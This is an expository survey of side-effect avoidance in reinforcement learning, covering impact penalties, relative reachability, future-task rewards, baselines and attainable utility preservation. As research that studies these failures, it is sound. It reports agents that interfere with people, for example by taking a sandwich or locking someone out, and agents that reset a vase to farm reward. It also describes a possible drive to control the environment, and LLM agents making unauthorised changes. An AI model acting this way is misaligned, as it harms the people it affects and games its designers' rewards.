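# Future tasks, random auxiliary rewards and state-inferred preferences as guards against side effects

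## Side effects, and two ways to guard against them

In reinforcement learning, a designer writes a reward function, which assigns a number to each situation, and an agent learns to collect as much reward as it can. A side effect is a change to the environment that the task did not require and that the reward function leaves out. In the usual example, a robot has to cross a room, and a vase stands on the shortest path to the far door. The designer rewards the robot for reaching the door but assigns no reward or penalty to the condition of the vase, so the robot knocks the vase over instead of taking a longer path around it.

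The robot has learned its task well. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) attributed such problems to rewards that cover one aspect of a large environment and so leave the agent indifferent to everything else. An agent that maximises such a reward may do major damage for a tiny gain on the task. A designer who thinks of the vase in advance can add a penalty for breaking it, but nobody can list everything else in a room that the robot might damage (Amodei and colleagues mention electrical sockets and the walls). Researchers often compare this with the frame problem of classical AI, where a full description of an action has to cover what stays the same as well as what changes.

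Language-model agents doing office work make the same kind of mistake. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested eleven models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on 201 email, calendar and ticket tasks. In one type of task, the user asks for a reply to a customer's email about an outage, and some agents also comment on a linked internal ticket. Of the 2,211 runs, 15.2% included a change the user had not authorised, as did 12.8% of the runs that met the goal. Ambiguous instructions, where the model should have asked a question before acting, account for much of both rates. On the 156 unambiguous tasks, 4.1% of successful runs included an unauthorised change. The benchmark counts unauthorised changes even if they did no harm.

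To score the runs, the benchmark's makers had to list the changes the user had permitted in each task. This is feasible for 201 tasks built from 47 templates, but not for an agent operating in an open environment. Most research on side effects is an attempt to do without such a list.

### The room as a decision process

The standard model here is the Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities of the next state given the current state and action, and a reward function. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state.

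Suppose the room has two rows of three squares. The robot starts at the top left, the vase is at the top middle, the door is at the top right, and the bottom row is clear. A state consists of the robot's position and whether the vase is whole. There are eleven states, six with the vase broken and five with it whole, because the robot breaks the vase if it enters that square. At each step, the robot can move to a neighbouring square or do nothing, which is called the no-op action. The designer's stated reward is 10 for reaching the door and 0 otherwise, and the task ends when the robot reaches the door.

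A discount factor, written γ and lying between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less: a reward that arrives after *t* steps counts at γ to the power *t* of its face value. The value of a state under a policy is the expected sum of discounted rewards from that state on. The most that any policy could collect from there is the attainable value of the state for that reward function. A Q-value attaches to an action as well as a state, and gives what the agent can expect if it takes that action first and acts as well as possible afterwards. With γ = 0.9, the robot at its starting square faces these choices:

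| First action | Best continuation | Q-value under the stated reward |
|---|---|---|
| Step onto the vase | One more step to the door | 8.1 |
| No-op | Then through the vase | 7.29 |
| Step down to the clear row | Three more steps to the door | 6.56 |

So the robot breaks the vase. Even idling for a step and then breaking it scores better than the detour.

Now suppose that the true reward, which captures what the designer wants, also includes a loss of 5 when the vase breaks. The direct route is then worth 8.1 − 4.5 = 3.6, much less than the detour. Any loss above about 1.7 would have been enough to make the detour better, so the designer only had to think of including the missing term, without making it large or setting it precisely.

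### A task part and an environment part

Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, offer a useful way to locate the omission. They split the reward that the designer wants into two components:

$$R(s) = R^{\text{task}}(s) + R^{\text{env}}(s)$$

The task part covers the job, which here means the reward of 10 for the door. The environment part covers how the agent should behave whatever its job is, and the vase belongs there. Designers usually get the task part roughly right because they built the agent for that job. Most omissions are in the environment part, because it has to cover everything else that could happen.

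Much of the environment part, though, comes down to leaving things as they are. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, gave the reason: people have already been acting in the places where robots will work, and have arranged them to suit themselves. A vase is whole and upright because somebody wanted it so. Lindner and colleagues conclude that a penalty on large changes to the present state can serve as a "coarse approximation" of the environment part. They write the resulting reward in a form that covers most published proposals:

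$$R(s_t) = R_{\text{stated}}(s_t) - \lambda \, d(s_t, b_t)$$

Here $b_t$ is the baseline, usually the state the environment would be in if the agent had done nothing, and $d$ measures how far the actual state $s_t$ deviates from it. The penalty weight λ sets how much the deviation counts against the stated reward. Using the agent's starting state as the baseline would be simpler, but Amodei and colleagues pointed out that an agent penalized for every departure from that state has an incentive to prevent changes it didn't cause, including those that other people make.

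The weight λ must be high enough to deter unnecessary changes but low enough to permit those the task needs. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) compares the vase with an omelette. Breaking a vase and breaking eggs are both irreversible, but the robot can reach the door without breaking the vase, whereas it cannot make an omelette without breaking eggs. A suitable λ makes the penalty larger than the small gain from a shorter walk and smaller than the large reward for the omelette. This works when the stated reward is large for the changes the designer wants, but it does not help with wanted changes that the designer forgot to reward.

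### What a penalty misses and what inference gets wrong

A designer can apply an impact penalty without knowing what anyone values, but the penalty falls on good and neutral changes as well as bad ones. Lindner and colleagues give the example of an AI system that runs a chemical plant and earns reward for production, minus a penalty on the mass of waste released. Because the penalty depends only on mass, the system may choose a reaction that releases a small amount of toxic waste over one that releases a larger amount of harmless waste. Tuning λ does not fix this. A high value shuts the plant down, and any value low enough to let it run leaves a risk of toxic waste. The same penalty would also discourage the system from capturing carbon dioxide, even if it found a way to do so at no cost.

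The alternative is to infer the missing part of the reward from evidence. Shah and colleagues infer it from the state of the environment, using an algorithm called reward learning by simulating the past (RLSP), which considers the histories that could have led to what the robot now sees. If a person has been walking around a room for some time and the vase in the middle is still intact, she probably took care to avoid it, and so probably wants it intact.

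Inference can separate wanted changes from unwanted ones. In one experiment by Shah and colleagues, a toy train runs on batteries, and Alice has already used one of her two to keep it going. She tells the robot only to go to a door. The two penalties tested for comparison both count putting the remaining battery in the train as a side effect, and the train stops under either one. The robot that infers Alice's preferences delivers the battery. It also infers, wrongly but harmlessly in this case, that Alice dislikes having batteries around, because a wish to be rid of them would have left almost the same evidence as a wish to keep the train running.

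In another room, the vase stood far from any route that Alice would sensibly have taken, so its survival was no evidence that she cared about it. The algorithm gave broken vases a weight close to zero, and the robot walked through the vase on the way to its goal. Both penalties kept the robot from doing this. The rooms are tiny simulations, with features chosen by hand and the rules of the environment known in advance, so they illustrate the two kinds of error but are weak evidence of how common either would be in practice. Penalties carry risks too, since in the chemical plant example one pushes the system towards the worse of two outcomes.

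The stated reward is another source of evidence. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats it as an observation about the true reward, made with a particular training environment in mind. If the designer considered only grass and dirt paths, the robot should not trust what its reward function implies about lava. The robot then plans for the worst of the rewards that remain plausible, which keeps it away from lava but also from unfamiliar things that are good. Krakovna and colleagues object that the method cannot help when the stated reward was already wrong for the training environment.

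### Relative reachability, and the distribution inside it

Most of the later penalties start from relative reachability, which Krakovna and colleagues proposed as a measure of deviation. An older idea was to penalise the agent according to how hard it would be to get back to the baseline state. That penalty reaches its maximum as soon as the agent does one irreversible thing, so that a hundred broken vases cost no more than one. Relative reachability looks at all the states instead, and averages the loss of access to them:

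$$d_{RR}(s_t; b_t) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s \in S} \max\big(\rho(b_t; s) - \rho(s_t; s),\, 0\big)$$

Here $|S|$ is the number of states, and $\rho(x; s)$ is the reachability of state $s$ from state $x$, a number between 0 and 1 that is higher the sooner the agent can get there. In the undiscounted version, it is the probability that the agent can get there at all. Because of the maximum with zero, the agent is penalized for states that have become harder to reach but gets no credit for states that have become easier to reach. In the room above, a robot that does nothing can still reach all eleven states. Once it has broken the vase, it can no longer reach the five states with a whole vase, so the undiscounted penalty is 5/11, or about 0.45. On the detour the penalty is zero, because the robot can always walk back. Krakovna and colleagues compared relative reachability with the older penalty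 on a small puzzle in which the agent must push a box out of its way, and the shortest route leaves the box stuck in a corner. Any push was irreversible in the strict sense, so the older penalty did not distinguish between pushes, and the agent took the short route with every baseline they tried. With relative reachability, it took the slightly longer route and left the box where it could still be moved. The exact calculation compares all pairs of states, so it is impractical for anything much larger than such puzzles.

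Relative reachability implicitly makes an assumption about preferences. The reachability of a state is the attainable value for a reward function that gives a reward of 1 on arrival in that state and 0 otherwise. Average reachability over all states is therefore the expected attainable value if we assume that the true reward is one of these functions, each equally likely.

In the room there are eleven such functions, and six of them reward states where the vase is broken, so the distribution slightly favours breaking it. The penalty still protects the vase because breaking it cannot be undone. The robot can satisfy any of the eleven functions while the vase is intact, but only those six once it is broken.

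This is a sound reason for caution when nobody knows anything about the true reward, but a weaker one when somebody does. Krakovna and colleagues noted that people often value access to some states far more than to others, and suggested giving each state a weight, perhaps learned from human feedback. Scaled to sum to one, these weights form a reward distribution, which assigns a probability to each candidate for the true reward. Later penalties also need a reward distribution. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) rewards the agent for remaining able to do an unknown later task, and gives every possible goal state the same probability. Attainable utility preservation (AUP), from *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019), penalises changes in attainable value for a set of auxiliary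 reward functions, which the agent is not asked to pursue and which may be random.

A uniform or random choice ignores the fact that the vase was whole when the robot arrived. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives an example in which such facts matter. On a grid of 48 by 48 squares, the true reward is high around one randomly placed square and low around another. Without further evidence, every square has an expected true reward of exactly zero, so there is no reason to prefer one to another. But people have worked on this environment before the agent arrives, so it starts out near the good square. If nobody deploys an agent, the expected total of discounted true reward is about 7.8, of which 4.1 comes from the quality of the starting state and 3.7 from the improvements people continue to make. Any course of events unrelated to the true reward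 has an expected total of zero. The sizes of these numbers depend on the choice of probabilities, which Marklund and colleagues call "quite arbitrary", but the example still shows that the starting state can carry a great deal of information that a uniform distribution ignores.

A penalty that protects the ability to satisfy many possible rewards depends on a distribution over those rewards, even if its designer never wrote one down. Which distribution should the penalty use, and could evidence, such as the state of the environment when the agent starts acting, supply a better one?

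## Rewarding the ability to complete unknown future tasks

The simplest reward distribution treats every state as an equally likely goal. In *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, Krakovna and colleagues argued for averaging over goals because people will probably want something else done in the same environment afterwards. A robot that breaks a vase while crossing a room cannot put flowers in it for a dinner party the next day. The broken vase would not matter if nobody were ever going to use the room again.

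The resulting measure is close to relative reachability, which was first proposed as a formula that seemed to fit. Victoria Krakovna, the lead author of both papers, told the podcast AXRP (2021) that the older proposal could look "a bit ad hoc", and that she found it reassuring to arrive at nearly the same measure by starting from a sequence of tasks. The derivation replaces the harder question of what counts as a side effect with the easier question of what somebody might ask for next. It also makes the list of possible tasks an explicit part of the method, so the designer has to choose that list.

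### The auxiliary reward

Krakovna and colleagues cut the sequence down to two tasks, the current one and one unknown task after it. Nobody resets the environment in between, so the future task starts from whatever state the agent has left behind. At step *T*, in state $s_T$, the agent receives its stated reward plus an auxiliary reward:

$$r_{\text{aux}}(s_T) = \sum_i \beta\, F(i)\, D(s_T)\, V_i^*(s_T)$$

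The sum runs over the possible future tasks. $F(i)$ is the probability that task $i$ comes next, and $V_i^*(s_T)$ is the attainable value of the current state for that task. Each task is to reach a particular goal state, with a reward of 1 on arrival and 0 otherwise. If the agent is $n$ steps from the goal, the attainable value is $\gamma^n$, or the expected value of $\gamma^n$ if $n$ is random. A goal that the agent can no longer reach adds nothing to the sum. Krakovna and colleagues use the uniform distribution, $F(i) = 1/|S|$.

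This distribution gives the vase some protection even if nobody would ever ask the robot to do anything with it, because every state with an intact vase is a possible goal. The dinner party example explains why future tasks matter, but it doesn't affect which tasks the formula counts.

The factor $D(s_T)$ accounts for when the future task begins. It equals 1 if the current task ends in $s_T$ and $1 - \gamma$ otherwise. This treats the discount factor as the probability that the current task continues for another step, so $1 - \gamma$ is the probability that it stops here and the future task begins. Suppose that $\gamma = 0.9$ and the current task takes three steps. The future task then begins in the starting state with probability 0.1, after one step with probability 0.09, after two steps with probability 0.081, and at the end with probability 0.729. These probabilities add up to 1 however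 long the current task takes, so the agent cannot change the total weight on future tasks by speeding up or slowing down. The original version of relative reachability instead applies the full penalty at every step until the task ends, which gives the agent an extra incentive to finish quickly.

The weight β sets the importance of future tasks relative to the current one, much as λ does for a penalty. Krakovna and colleagues choose the highest β at which the agent still completes its task. Krakovna told AXRP that in practice a designer would start with a weight so high that the agent does nothing, then lower it until the agent begins to act. This relies on a fairly wide range of weights at which the agent does its job and still avoids side effects, because a designer who lowers the weight in steps may skip over a narrow range. She recalled finding a wide enough range in the box-pushing puzzle,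 but did not know whether more complex environments would have one.

A reviewer of the paper by Krakovna and colleagues asked whether such an agent would ever cook eggs for breakfast, since it might need them for a cake later. A suitable β solves this problem, as a suitable λ did for the omelette. But the same β applies to every future task. If the current task uses up a lot of options, the designer has to lower the weight on all future tasks, including those that don't involve eggs, so the vase loses protection too.

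The reviewers also doubted that goals worth either 1 or 0 could represent people's more complex preferences. Krakovna and colleagues expect that most complicated tasks break down into simple ones. For example, a robot that has kept two vases intact can also do a job that needs both. Another objection was that a robot walking through a museum would need a future task for every statue. The uniform distribution includes these tasks, since every arrangement of the museum is a possible goal. But problems arise when there are too many states to sum over and the agent has to estimate the sum from a handful of them.

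The older reversibility reward, which the agent receives for staying able to return to its starting state, is the same formula with a single future task, whose goal is $s_0$ and whose probability is 1. After its first irreversible action, the agent can no longer reach that goal, so the reward gives it no reason to avoid further irreversible actions. The uniform distribution includes the starting state among its many goals, so it still covers everything that the reversibility reward covers.

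### The motive to interfere

The auxiliary reward falls whenever a future task becomes harder, whatever the cause. If a person eats a sandwich, all tasks that involve the sandwich become impossible, and the agent can avoid losing reward by taking the sandwich away from her. Krakovna and colleagues call this interference, meaning a departure from the baseline for some purpose other than the current task.

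Their formal test removes the task altogether. Set the stated reward to zero everywhere, so that only the auxiliary reward is left, and write $W_\pi(s_0)$ for the expected discounted total that a policy π collects from the starting state. Let π′ be the baseline policy, such as always choosing the no-op action. An interference incentive exists if there is any policy π with

$$W_\pi(s_0) > W_{\pi'}(s_0)$$

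In other words, an agent that has no task should have no reason to do anything.

Krakovna and colleagues show that the basic reward fails this test even in an environment with only two states. Their example is abstract, but the sandwich can illustrate it. In state $x_0$ the sandwich is on the plate, and in $x_1$ the person has eaten it. If the agent does nothing, the environment moves from $x_0$ to $x_1$ and stays there permanently. If the agent keeps the plate out of reach, the environment stays in $x_0$. The two possible future tasks have $x_0$ and $x_1$ as their goal states, with probabilities $F(0)$ and $F(1)$.

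Let γ = 0.9 and β = 1, and let both tasks have probability ½. While the sandwich is on the plate, the goal $x_0$ has an attainable value of 1 because the agent is already there, and $x_1$ has a value of 0.9 because it is one step away. The auxiliary reward per step is therefore 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.095. After the person has eaten, the values are 0 and 1, and the reward per step is 0.05. An agent that does nothing collects 0.095 once and 0.05 at every later step, for a discounted total of 0.545. An agent that holds on to the plate collects 0.095 at every step, for a discounted total of 0.95.

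In general, interfering beats doing nothing when

$$F(0) > (1 - \gamma)\,F(1)$$

With a discount of 0.9, the condition is $F(0) > 0.1\,F(1)$. Since the two probabilities sum to 1, the agent has an incentive to interfere whenever the task with the uneaten sandwich has a probability above 1/11, or about 9%. At a discount of 0.99, the threshold drops to about 1%. Almost any uncertainty about the future favours keeping the sandwich, because keeping it delays the other task by only one step, while losing it makes one of the tasks permanently impossible.

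The larger test case is a sushi restaurant. A conveyor belt moves a dish one square to the right after each of the agent's actions, and a hungry person eats the dish if it reaches the end. The agent only has to reach a goal square, but it can push the dish off the belt by stepping into it. In the version Krakovna and colleagues used in 2020, the fastest path leaves the dish alone, and an agent with no auxiliary reward took that path. With the basic future-task reward, an exact version of the agent took a detour to push the dish off the belt in every episode, so the interference came only from the reward meant to prevent harm. Krakovna later added, in a note to the AXRP interview, that an agent with this incentive might seek control of its environment to keep it stable and stop people from eliminating options.

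### Filtering out tasks that would have disappeared anyway

To remove the incentive, Krakovna and colleagues compare the agent with a hypothetical copy that has followed the baseline policy since the beginning. Suppose the agent is in state $s_T$ after *T* steps. The algorithm runs the baseline policy from $s_0$ for the same number of steps, which leads to a state $s'_T$. It then draws a future task and imagines two agents attempting it, one from $s_T$ and a reference agent from $s'_T$. Whichever arrives first has to wait for the other, and the reward of 1 comes only when both have reached the goal. If the agent is $n$ steps from goal $i$ and the reference agent is $n'$ steps from it, the value of the task, written $V_i^*(s_T, s'_T)$, becomes

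$$\mathbb{E}\left[\gamma^{\max(n,\, n')}\right]$$

In a deterministic environment, where each action has exactly one possible outcome, this is just the smaller of the two attainable values:

$$V_i^*(s_T, s'_T) = \min\big(V_i^*(s_T),\, V_i^*(s'_T)\big)$$

The agent therefore gets no credit for being able to do something it could not have done by default. In the sandwich example, the baseline has reached $x_1$ after one step, and from there the attainable value of the uneaten-sandwich task is 0. Holding on to the plate no longer adds reward for that task, and the agent is still one step late for the other task. Its total falls from 0.95 to 0.5, less than the 0.545 for doing nothing.

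The minimum also explains the connection with relative reachability. The smaller of two numbers is equal to the second number minus any amount by which it exceeds the first. Averaged over a uniform distribution of goals, this gives

$$\sum_i F(i)\min\big(V_i^*(s_T), V_i^*(s'_T)\big) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_i V_i^*(s'_T) \;-\; d_{RR}(s_T; s'_T)$$

The first term on the right depends only on the baseline state, which the agent cannot change because the baseline runs from the start of the episode. The rest is the relative reachability penalty, so the two methods give the agent the same incentives, apart from the difference in timing described above.

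The proof that the filter removes interference takes only a few lines. Fix a deterministic environment, a time *T* and a goal *i*. The slower of the two imagined agents cannot arrive before the reference agent does, and later arrivals are worth less, so

$$\gamma^{\max(n,\, n')} \le \gamma^{n'}$$

The right-hand side is what the agent would have received if it had followed the baseline, because its state would then be the same as the reference state. The inequality holds for every goal at every time. Weighting it by $F(i)$ and adding up the discounted rewards gives $W_\pi(s_0) \le W_{\pi'}(s_0)$ for every policy π, so no policy does better than the baseline when there is no task.

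This guarantee is weaker than it may appear, because a real agent has a task. Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, pointed out that the condition only identifies the best policy when there is no task reward. With a task reward, the agent will choose some other policy, and many auxiliary rewards would satisfy the condition but rank those other policies differently from one another. Krakovna agreed and called the definition a candidate rather than the final answer.

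The baseline policy also has a limited role. It only represents what would have happened by default, and the agent is free to do better on its task. This answers a reviewer of Krakovna and colleagues who complained that doing nothing seems a bad standard for a self-driving car, which would never get anywhere. The default may include bad outcomes. If somebody dies while the agent does nothing, the filter doesn't count the death as an effect of the agent, and the agent gets no credit for having been able to prevent it. Krakovna and colleagues take the baseline policy as given and leave open how to define "doing nothing" for a system with no obvious no-op action.

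### Chance events

The proof does not apply to environments that involve chance. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a person who walks into the room 10% of the time and knocks over a vase. The agent should not stop her in those cases, and it should not break the vase itself in the other 90%.

The algorithm causes a problem by drawing chance events separately for the agent and the reference agent. Consider a future task that needs the vase whole. If the agent does nothing, its vase and the reference agent's vase each survive independently with probability 0.9, so both agents can complete the task with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. If the agent locks the door, its own vase always survives, and the probability rises to 0.9. Tasks that need a broken vase hardly matter here, because the agent can always break the vase later. The agent therefore has an incentive to lock the person out.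 The inequality in the proof still holds, but its right-hand side is no longer what an agent earns by doing nothing, because chance events may have turned out differently for the agent and the reference agent.

Krakovna and colleagues suggest fixing the random seed that a simulator uses to generate chance events, so that both face the same events. The environment is deterministic for any one seed, so the proof applies again. The real world has no seed that anyone could fix, and Krakovna told AXRP that she had no satisfactory answer for it.

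### Running the baseline from the start or restarting it at each step

The future-task method compares the actual world with one in which the agent has done nothing since the beginning. Krakovna and colleagues had earlier recommended a stepwise baseline, which attainable utility preservation (AUP) also uses. This baseline is the state the environment would be in if the agent had done nothing instead of its last action, with everything before that action unchanged.

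Restarting the baseline was meant to prevent a problem that Krakovna and colleagues called offsetting. In their example, a vase on a conveyor belt will break when it reaches the end, and the agent receives a reward for taking it off. If the agent does nothing, the vase breaks, so under a baseline run from the start, the rescued vase is a deviation and the agent keeps receiving a penalty for it. The agent can collect its reward and then put the vase back on the belt, so that it breaks as it would have in the baseline. With a stepwise baseline, the agent receives the penalty only once, at the same time as the reward. The rescued vase is then part of the default, so the agent leaves it where it is.

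But restarting can miss delayed effects. If the agent drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is still whole one step later, and by the time it hits the ground, its fall has become part of the default. The usual fix is an inaction rollout, which predicts what will happen if the agent does nothing from a given state onward. The penalty for each action then depends on how the rollout from the state after the action compares with the rollout from the state that doing nothing would have produced. The agent is penalized as soon as it lets go of the vase, because the vase breaks only in the first rollout.

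Krakovna and colleagues found a case that the rollouts do not fix. An agent has to open the front door to go to the store, and if the door stays open, the wind will knock over a vase in the house. When the agent opens the door, the rollout includes the broken vase, so the agent is penalized. It cannot avoid this penalty because there is no other way out of the house. Once it is outside, the open door and the coming wind are part of the new default. Closing the door would save the vase but would not undo the penalty, so the agent walks to the store and leaves the door open. With a baseline that starts at the beginning, the comparison is always with a house whose door is closed and whose vase is whole, so the agent has a reason to close the door behind it.

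Krakovna, writing as Vika (2020), gives a more alarming example of the same structure in *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures*. A car accelerates to reach its destination, then keeps moving at a constant speed unless the agent acts. A pedestrian is crossing at a red light ahead. A stepwise baseline applies the penalty for hitting her when the car accelerates. After that, continuing is the default, so the baseline gives the agent no reason to brake and may even penalise braking.

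When the agent closes the door or puts the vase back on the belt, it is offsetting, which means undoing something it did earlier. But opening the door was only a means to the task, while rescuing the vase was the task itself. A stepwise baseline discourages both kinds of offsetting, and a baseline run from the start encourages both. Krakovna and colleagues prefer the baseline run from the start and rely on the stated reward to keep the agent from undoing the task. If the agent receives a reward in every state where the vase is whole, instead of once for lifting it, it loses reward by breaking the vase afterwards. This seems a fair demand on the designer, who has to describe success but does not have to list everything that could go wrong. Krakovna admitted to AXRP that the reward in the vase example was poor. In an early version of the environment, the agent had repeatedly put the vase back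 and lifted it off again to collect more reward.

Filan was less sure that designers could manage their share. If an AI system finds a cure for cancer, people will live longer and do many things they otherwise would not have done. The cure is worth having because of these effects, but no designer could write them all into the reward, and a baseline in which the cure never existed counts them as deviations. Krakovna had no good answer to this. In her post, she describes one possible compromise, in which the baseline restarts only when the agent receives a reward for its task. The rescued vase would then become part of the default, while the open door would not. This requires a reward that comes only on success, and it still needs rollouts to catch effects that arrive after a restart. In the interview she called such resets "hacky". She added that a baseline run from the start becomes less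 relevant the longer an agent operates, because it compares the present with a world in which the agent has been idle for months or years.

The future-task reward has another reason not to restart the baseline at each step. Its agreement with relative reachability depends on a term that the agent cannot influence. If the baseline restarts, the agent's actions change that term, and the agent can increase it by taking the sushi off the belt, so that every later baseline still contains the sushi. The agent would then have an incentive to interfere again, for a different reason. A penalty for lost options does not contain this term, so a stepwise baseline does less harm there, and some researchers still use one. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* (2025) does so because restarting avoids penalizing a single action repeatedly and guarantees that inaction is not penalized.

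### Gridworld experiments

Krakovna and colleagues tested the method on small grids in which the agent moves in four directions or stays put. These include the sushi belt, a room with a vase on the shortest path, and the puzzle in which the shortest path leaves a box stuck in a corner. Two larger puzzles, called Soko-coin after the game Sokoban, contain two or three boxes and an equal number of coins. The agent has to collect all the coins, and it can reach them faster by pushing the boxes into positions where it can no longer move them. Each coin disappears when the agent picks it up, so the task itself is irreversible.

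They compared agents with no auxiliary reward, with the reversibility reward, and with the future-task reward. An exact version of the future-task agent stores a separate value for each combination of state and goal. Another version estimates these values with a small neural network that takes a state and a goal as inputs. Both estimate the sum over future tasks from a sample of ten goals. The table gives the average number of side effects per episode, or interferences for the sushi belt, over the last 1,000 episodes of training.

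| Auxiliary reward | Sushi | Vase | Box | Soko-coin, 2 boxes | Soko-coin, 3 boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Reversibility | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Future tasks, no baseline, exact | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | out of memory |
| Future tasks, with baseline, exact | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | out of memory |
| Future tasks, no baseline, network | 0.64 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |
| Future tasks, with baseline, network | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

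The exact version with a baseline behaved correctly in every environment where it could run. The reversibility reward protected the vase, but it made no difference in the puzzles, where the agent loses the reward as soon as it pushes a box or picks up a coin. It scored perfectly on the sushi belt only because the belt keeps moving. The agent can never return to the starting state, so the reward is always zero and gives it no reason to touch the sushi.

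The baseline cut the network's interference in the sushi restaurant from 0.64 to 0.05 per episode. It made no difference in the other environments, because nothing changes there unless the agent changes it.

The network version might work in larger environments, but its results are more mixed. In the three-box puzzle it caused 1.04 side effects (stuck boxes) per episode, compared with 3 when there was no auxiliary reward. The failure rate per box rose with the number of boxes, from 0.22 with one box to about 0.27 with two and 0.35 with three. The network was small (one hidden layer of 30 units in each half), so a larger one might well do better.

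The choice of β makes all these numbers somewhat favourable. For each agent, Krakovna and colleagues tried eight values between 0.3 and 1,000 and kept the highest one at which the agent still earned full reward on its task, or 90% of it for the network. They could tune β this way because the agent trained for at least 50,000 episodes in the same grid, where breaking things did no real harm. A household robot cannot practise this way in the house it is supposed to protect. In 2021 Krakovna told AXRP that even basic tests in more realistic settings, such as a simulated room with walls and several vases, were still missing.

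### Choosing the future tasks

Krakovna and colleagues used a uniform distribution over future tasks as a placeholder. They end by suggesting that human preferences could be included either by learning the task distribution *F* from human feedback or by using the auxiliary reward as a starting point for a reward that the agent learns from people.

Krakovna had come to think that some information of this kind was unavoidable, and told AXRP that an impact measure probably cannot be useful unless it reflects human values to some degree. Suppose a robot knocks a bucket of water into a swimming pool. This matters only if the water was special in some way, which depends on the owner's preferences. In a comment under the post by Vika, Krakovna suggested that an agent could learn some of the weights without asking anyone, by observing how people have arranged the world, as reward learning by simulating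 the past does. It might then give more weight to states in which the cats are alive. One objection is that an agent that can learn all this might as well learn the whole reward. She was unsure about that, but thought a separate term for low impact would at least be easier for people to inspect.

Research on household robots has developed a close relative of the method. Dhakal, Talukder and Stein (2023), in *Anticipatory Planning*, let a robot choose how to finish its current task by adding the cost of the task to the expected cost of the next one:

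$$\text{cost of current task} + \sum_{\tau'} P(\tau')\, V_{\tau'}(s)$$

Here *s* is the state in which the robot leaves the environment, $P(\tau')$ is the probability that the next task is τ′, and $V_{\tau'}(s)$ is the cost of completing that task from *s*. A robot clearing a plate off the dining table should put it in the sink instead of on the desk, because somebody will probably want it washed. In simulations with coloured blocks, planning for likely next tasks lowered total costs by 5%, and by 11% if the robot could also prepare the environment before receiving its first task.

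By the definition above, this preparation is interference, since the robot rearranges things without having been given a task. No baseline prevents it, and nobody would want one here, because the next task comes from a list of 20 to 25 that the researchers wrote for each environment, so the robot is preparing for the kind of task it will actually be given. With a uniform distribution over all states, nobody would ever assign most of the imagined tasks, and rearranging the house for them would be a nuisance. The need for the baseline filter therefore depends partly on how good the task distribution is. But even a good list of the robot's own tasks would give it no reason to let a person eat her sandwich, because the method protects the agent's own options, as *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) points out.

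*Courteous Anticipation* (Talukder, Phillips and Stein, 2026) extended the planning method to several robots, each with its own distribution of tasks. Planning with foresight lowered total costs by 10.4% in a home with two robots and by 20.5% in a restaurant with three. But the distributions are again given in advance. Neither planner implements the first of the two suggestions, which was to learn from people what they are likely to want.

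The second suggestion concerns what an agent should assume before it receives any feedback. In *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback*, Anand and Saisubramanian (2024) train a robot to predict which of its actions have harmful side effects. The robot can ask a person to approve an action, correct it, or say which of two actions is safer, and the method chooses the questions that should teach it the most for the effort involved. The robot initially assumes that none of its actions has side effects, so it will walk through a vase unless it learns not to, either from an answer about the vase or by generalising from other answers. A robot that started from the future-task reward would assume the opposite and avoid the vase until somebody told it that the vase did not matter. Krakovna and colleagues expected that this would reduce the feedback people have to give, but they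 did not test it.

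## Random auxiliary rewards in place of unknown preferences

Attainable utility preservation (AUP) prepares an agent for a correction to its current task, whereas the future-task reward prepares it for the next task. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) treats reward design as a game with many rounds. The designers write a reward function, and the agent computes the best policy for it and follows it. The designers then see what went wrong and correct the function, and the agent continues from the state where the last round ended. The aim is low regret over the whole game, where regret is the gap between the true reward the agent collects and the most it could have collected.

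Suppose a factory robot's first reward function sends it to the wrong place. The designers lose some time and fix the function. If the robot also breaks an expensive machine on the way, fixing the function does not repair the machine, and the robot will do worse in every later round. So the designers can recover from mistakes as long as the true reward stays attainable. But nobody can write down the true reward, so the agent cannot check whether an action would make that reward unattainable. AUP has the agent check a set of other reward functions instead.

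### The penalty

The designer supplies *N* auxiliary reward functions, and the agent estimates a Q-value $Q_i(s, a)$ for each of them. The penalty for taking action $a$ in state $s$ is the total amount by which these values differ from what they would be under the no-op action, written ∅:

$$\text{Penalty}(s,a) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \big|Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)\big|$$

The agent then maximises the stated reward minus a scaled version of this penalty:

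$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a) = R_{\text{stated}}(s,a) - \lambda\,\frac{\text{Penalty}(s,a)}{\text{Scale}(s)}, \qquad \text{Scale}(s) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} Q_i(s,\varnothing)$$

Suppose there are two auxiliary functions. If the agent does nothing for a step, it can go on to collect 10 under one and 6 under the other. If it pushes a crate, it can collect 7 under each. The loss of 3 and the gain of 1 both count against the agent, so the penalty is 3 + 1 = 4. The scale is 16, so pushing the crate reduces the agent's reward by λ/4.

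The penalty is divided by a scale because reward functions have no natural units. Doubling every auxiliary reward would express the same preferences but double the penalty, and dividing by the scale cancels this. Adding a constant to every reward still weakens the deterrent, because it raises the scale without changing the penalty before division. Turner and colleagues mention dividing by the penalty for some mild action instead, which removes this dependence too.

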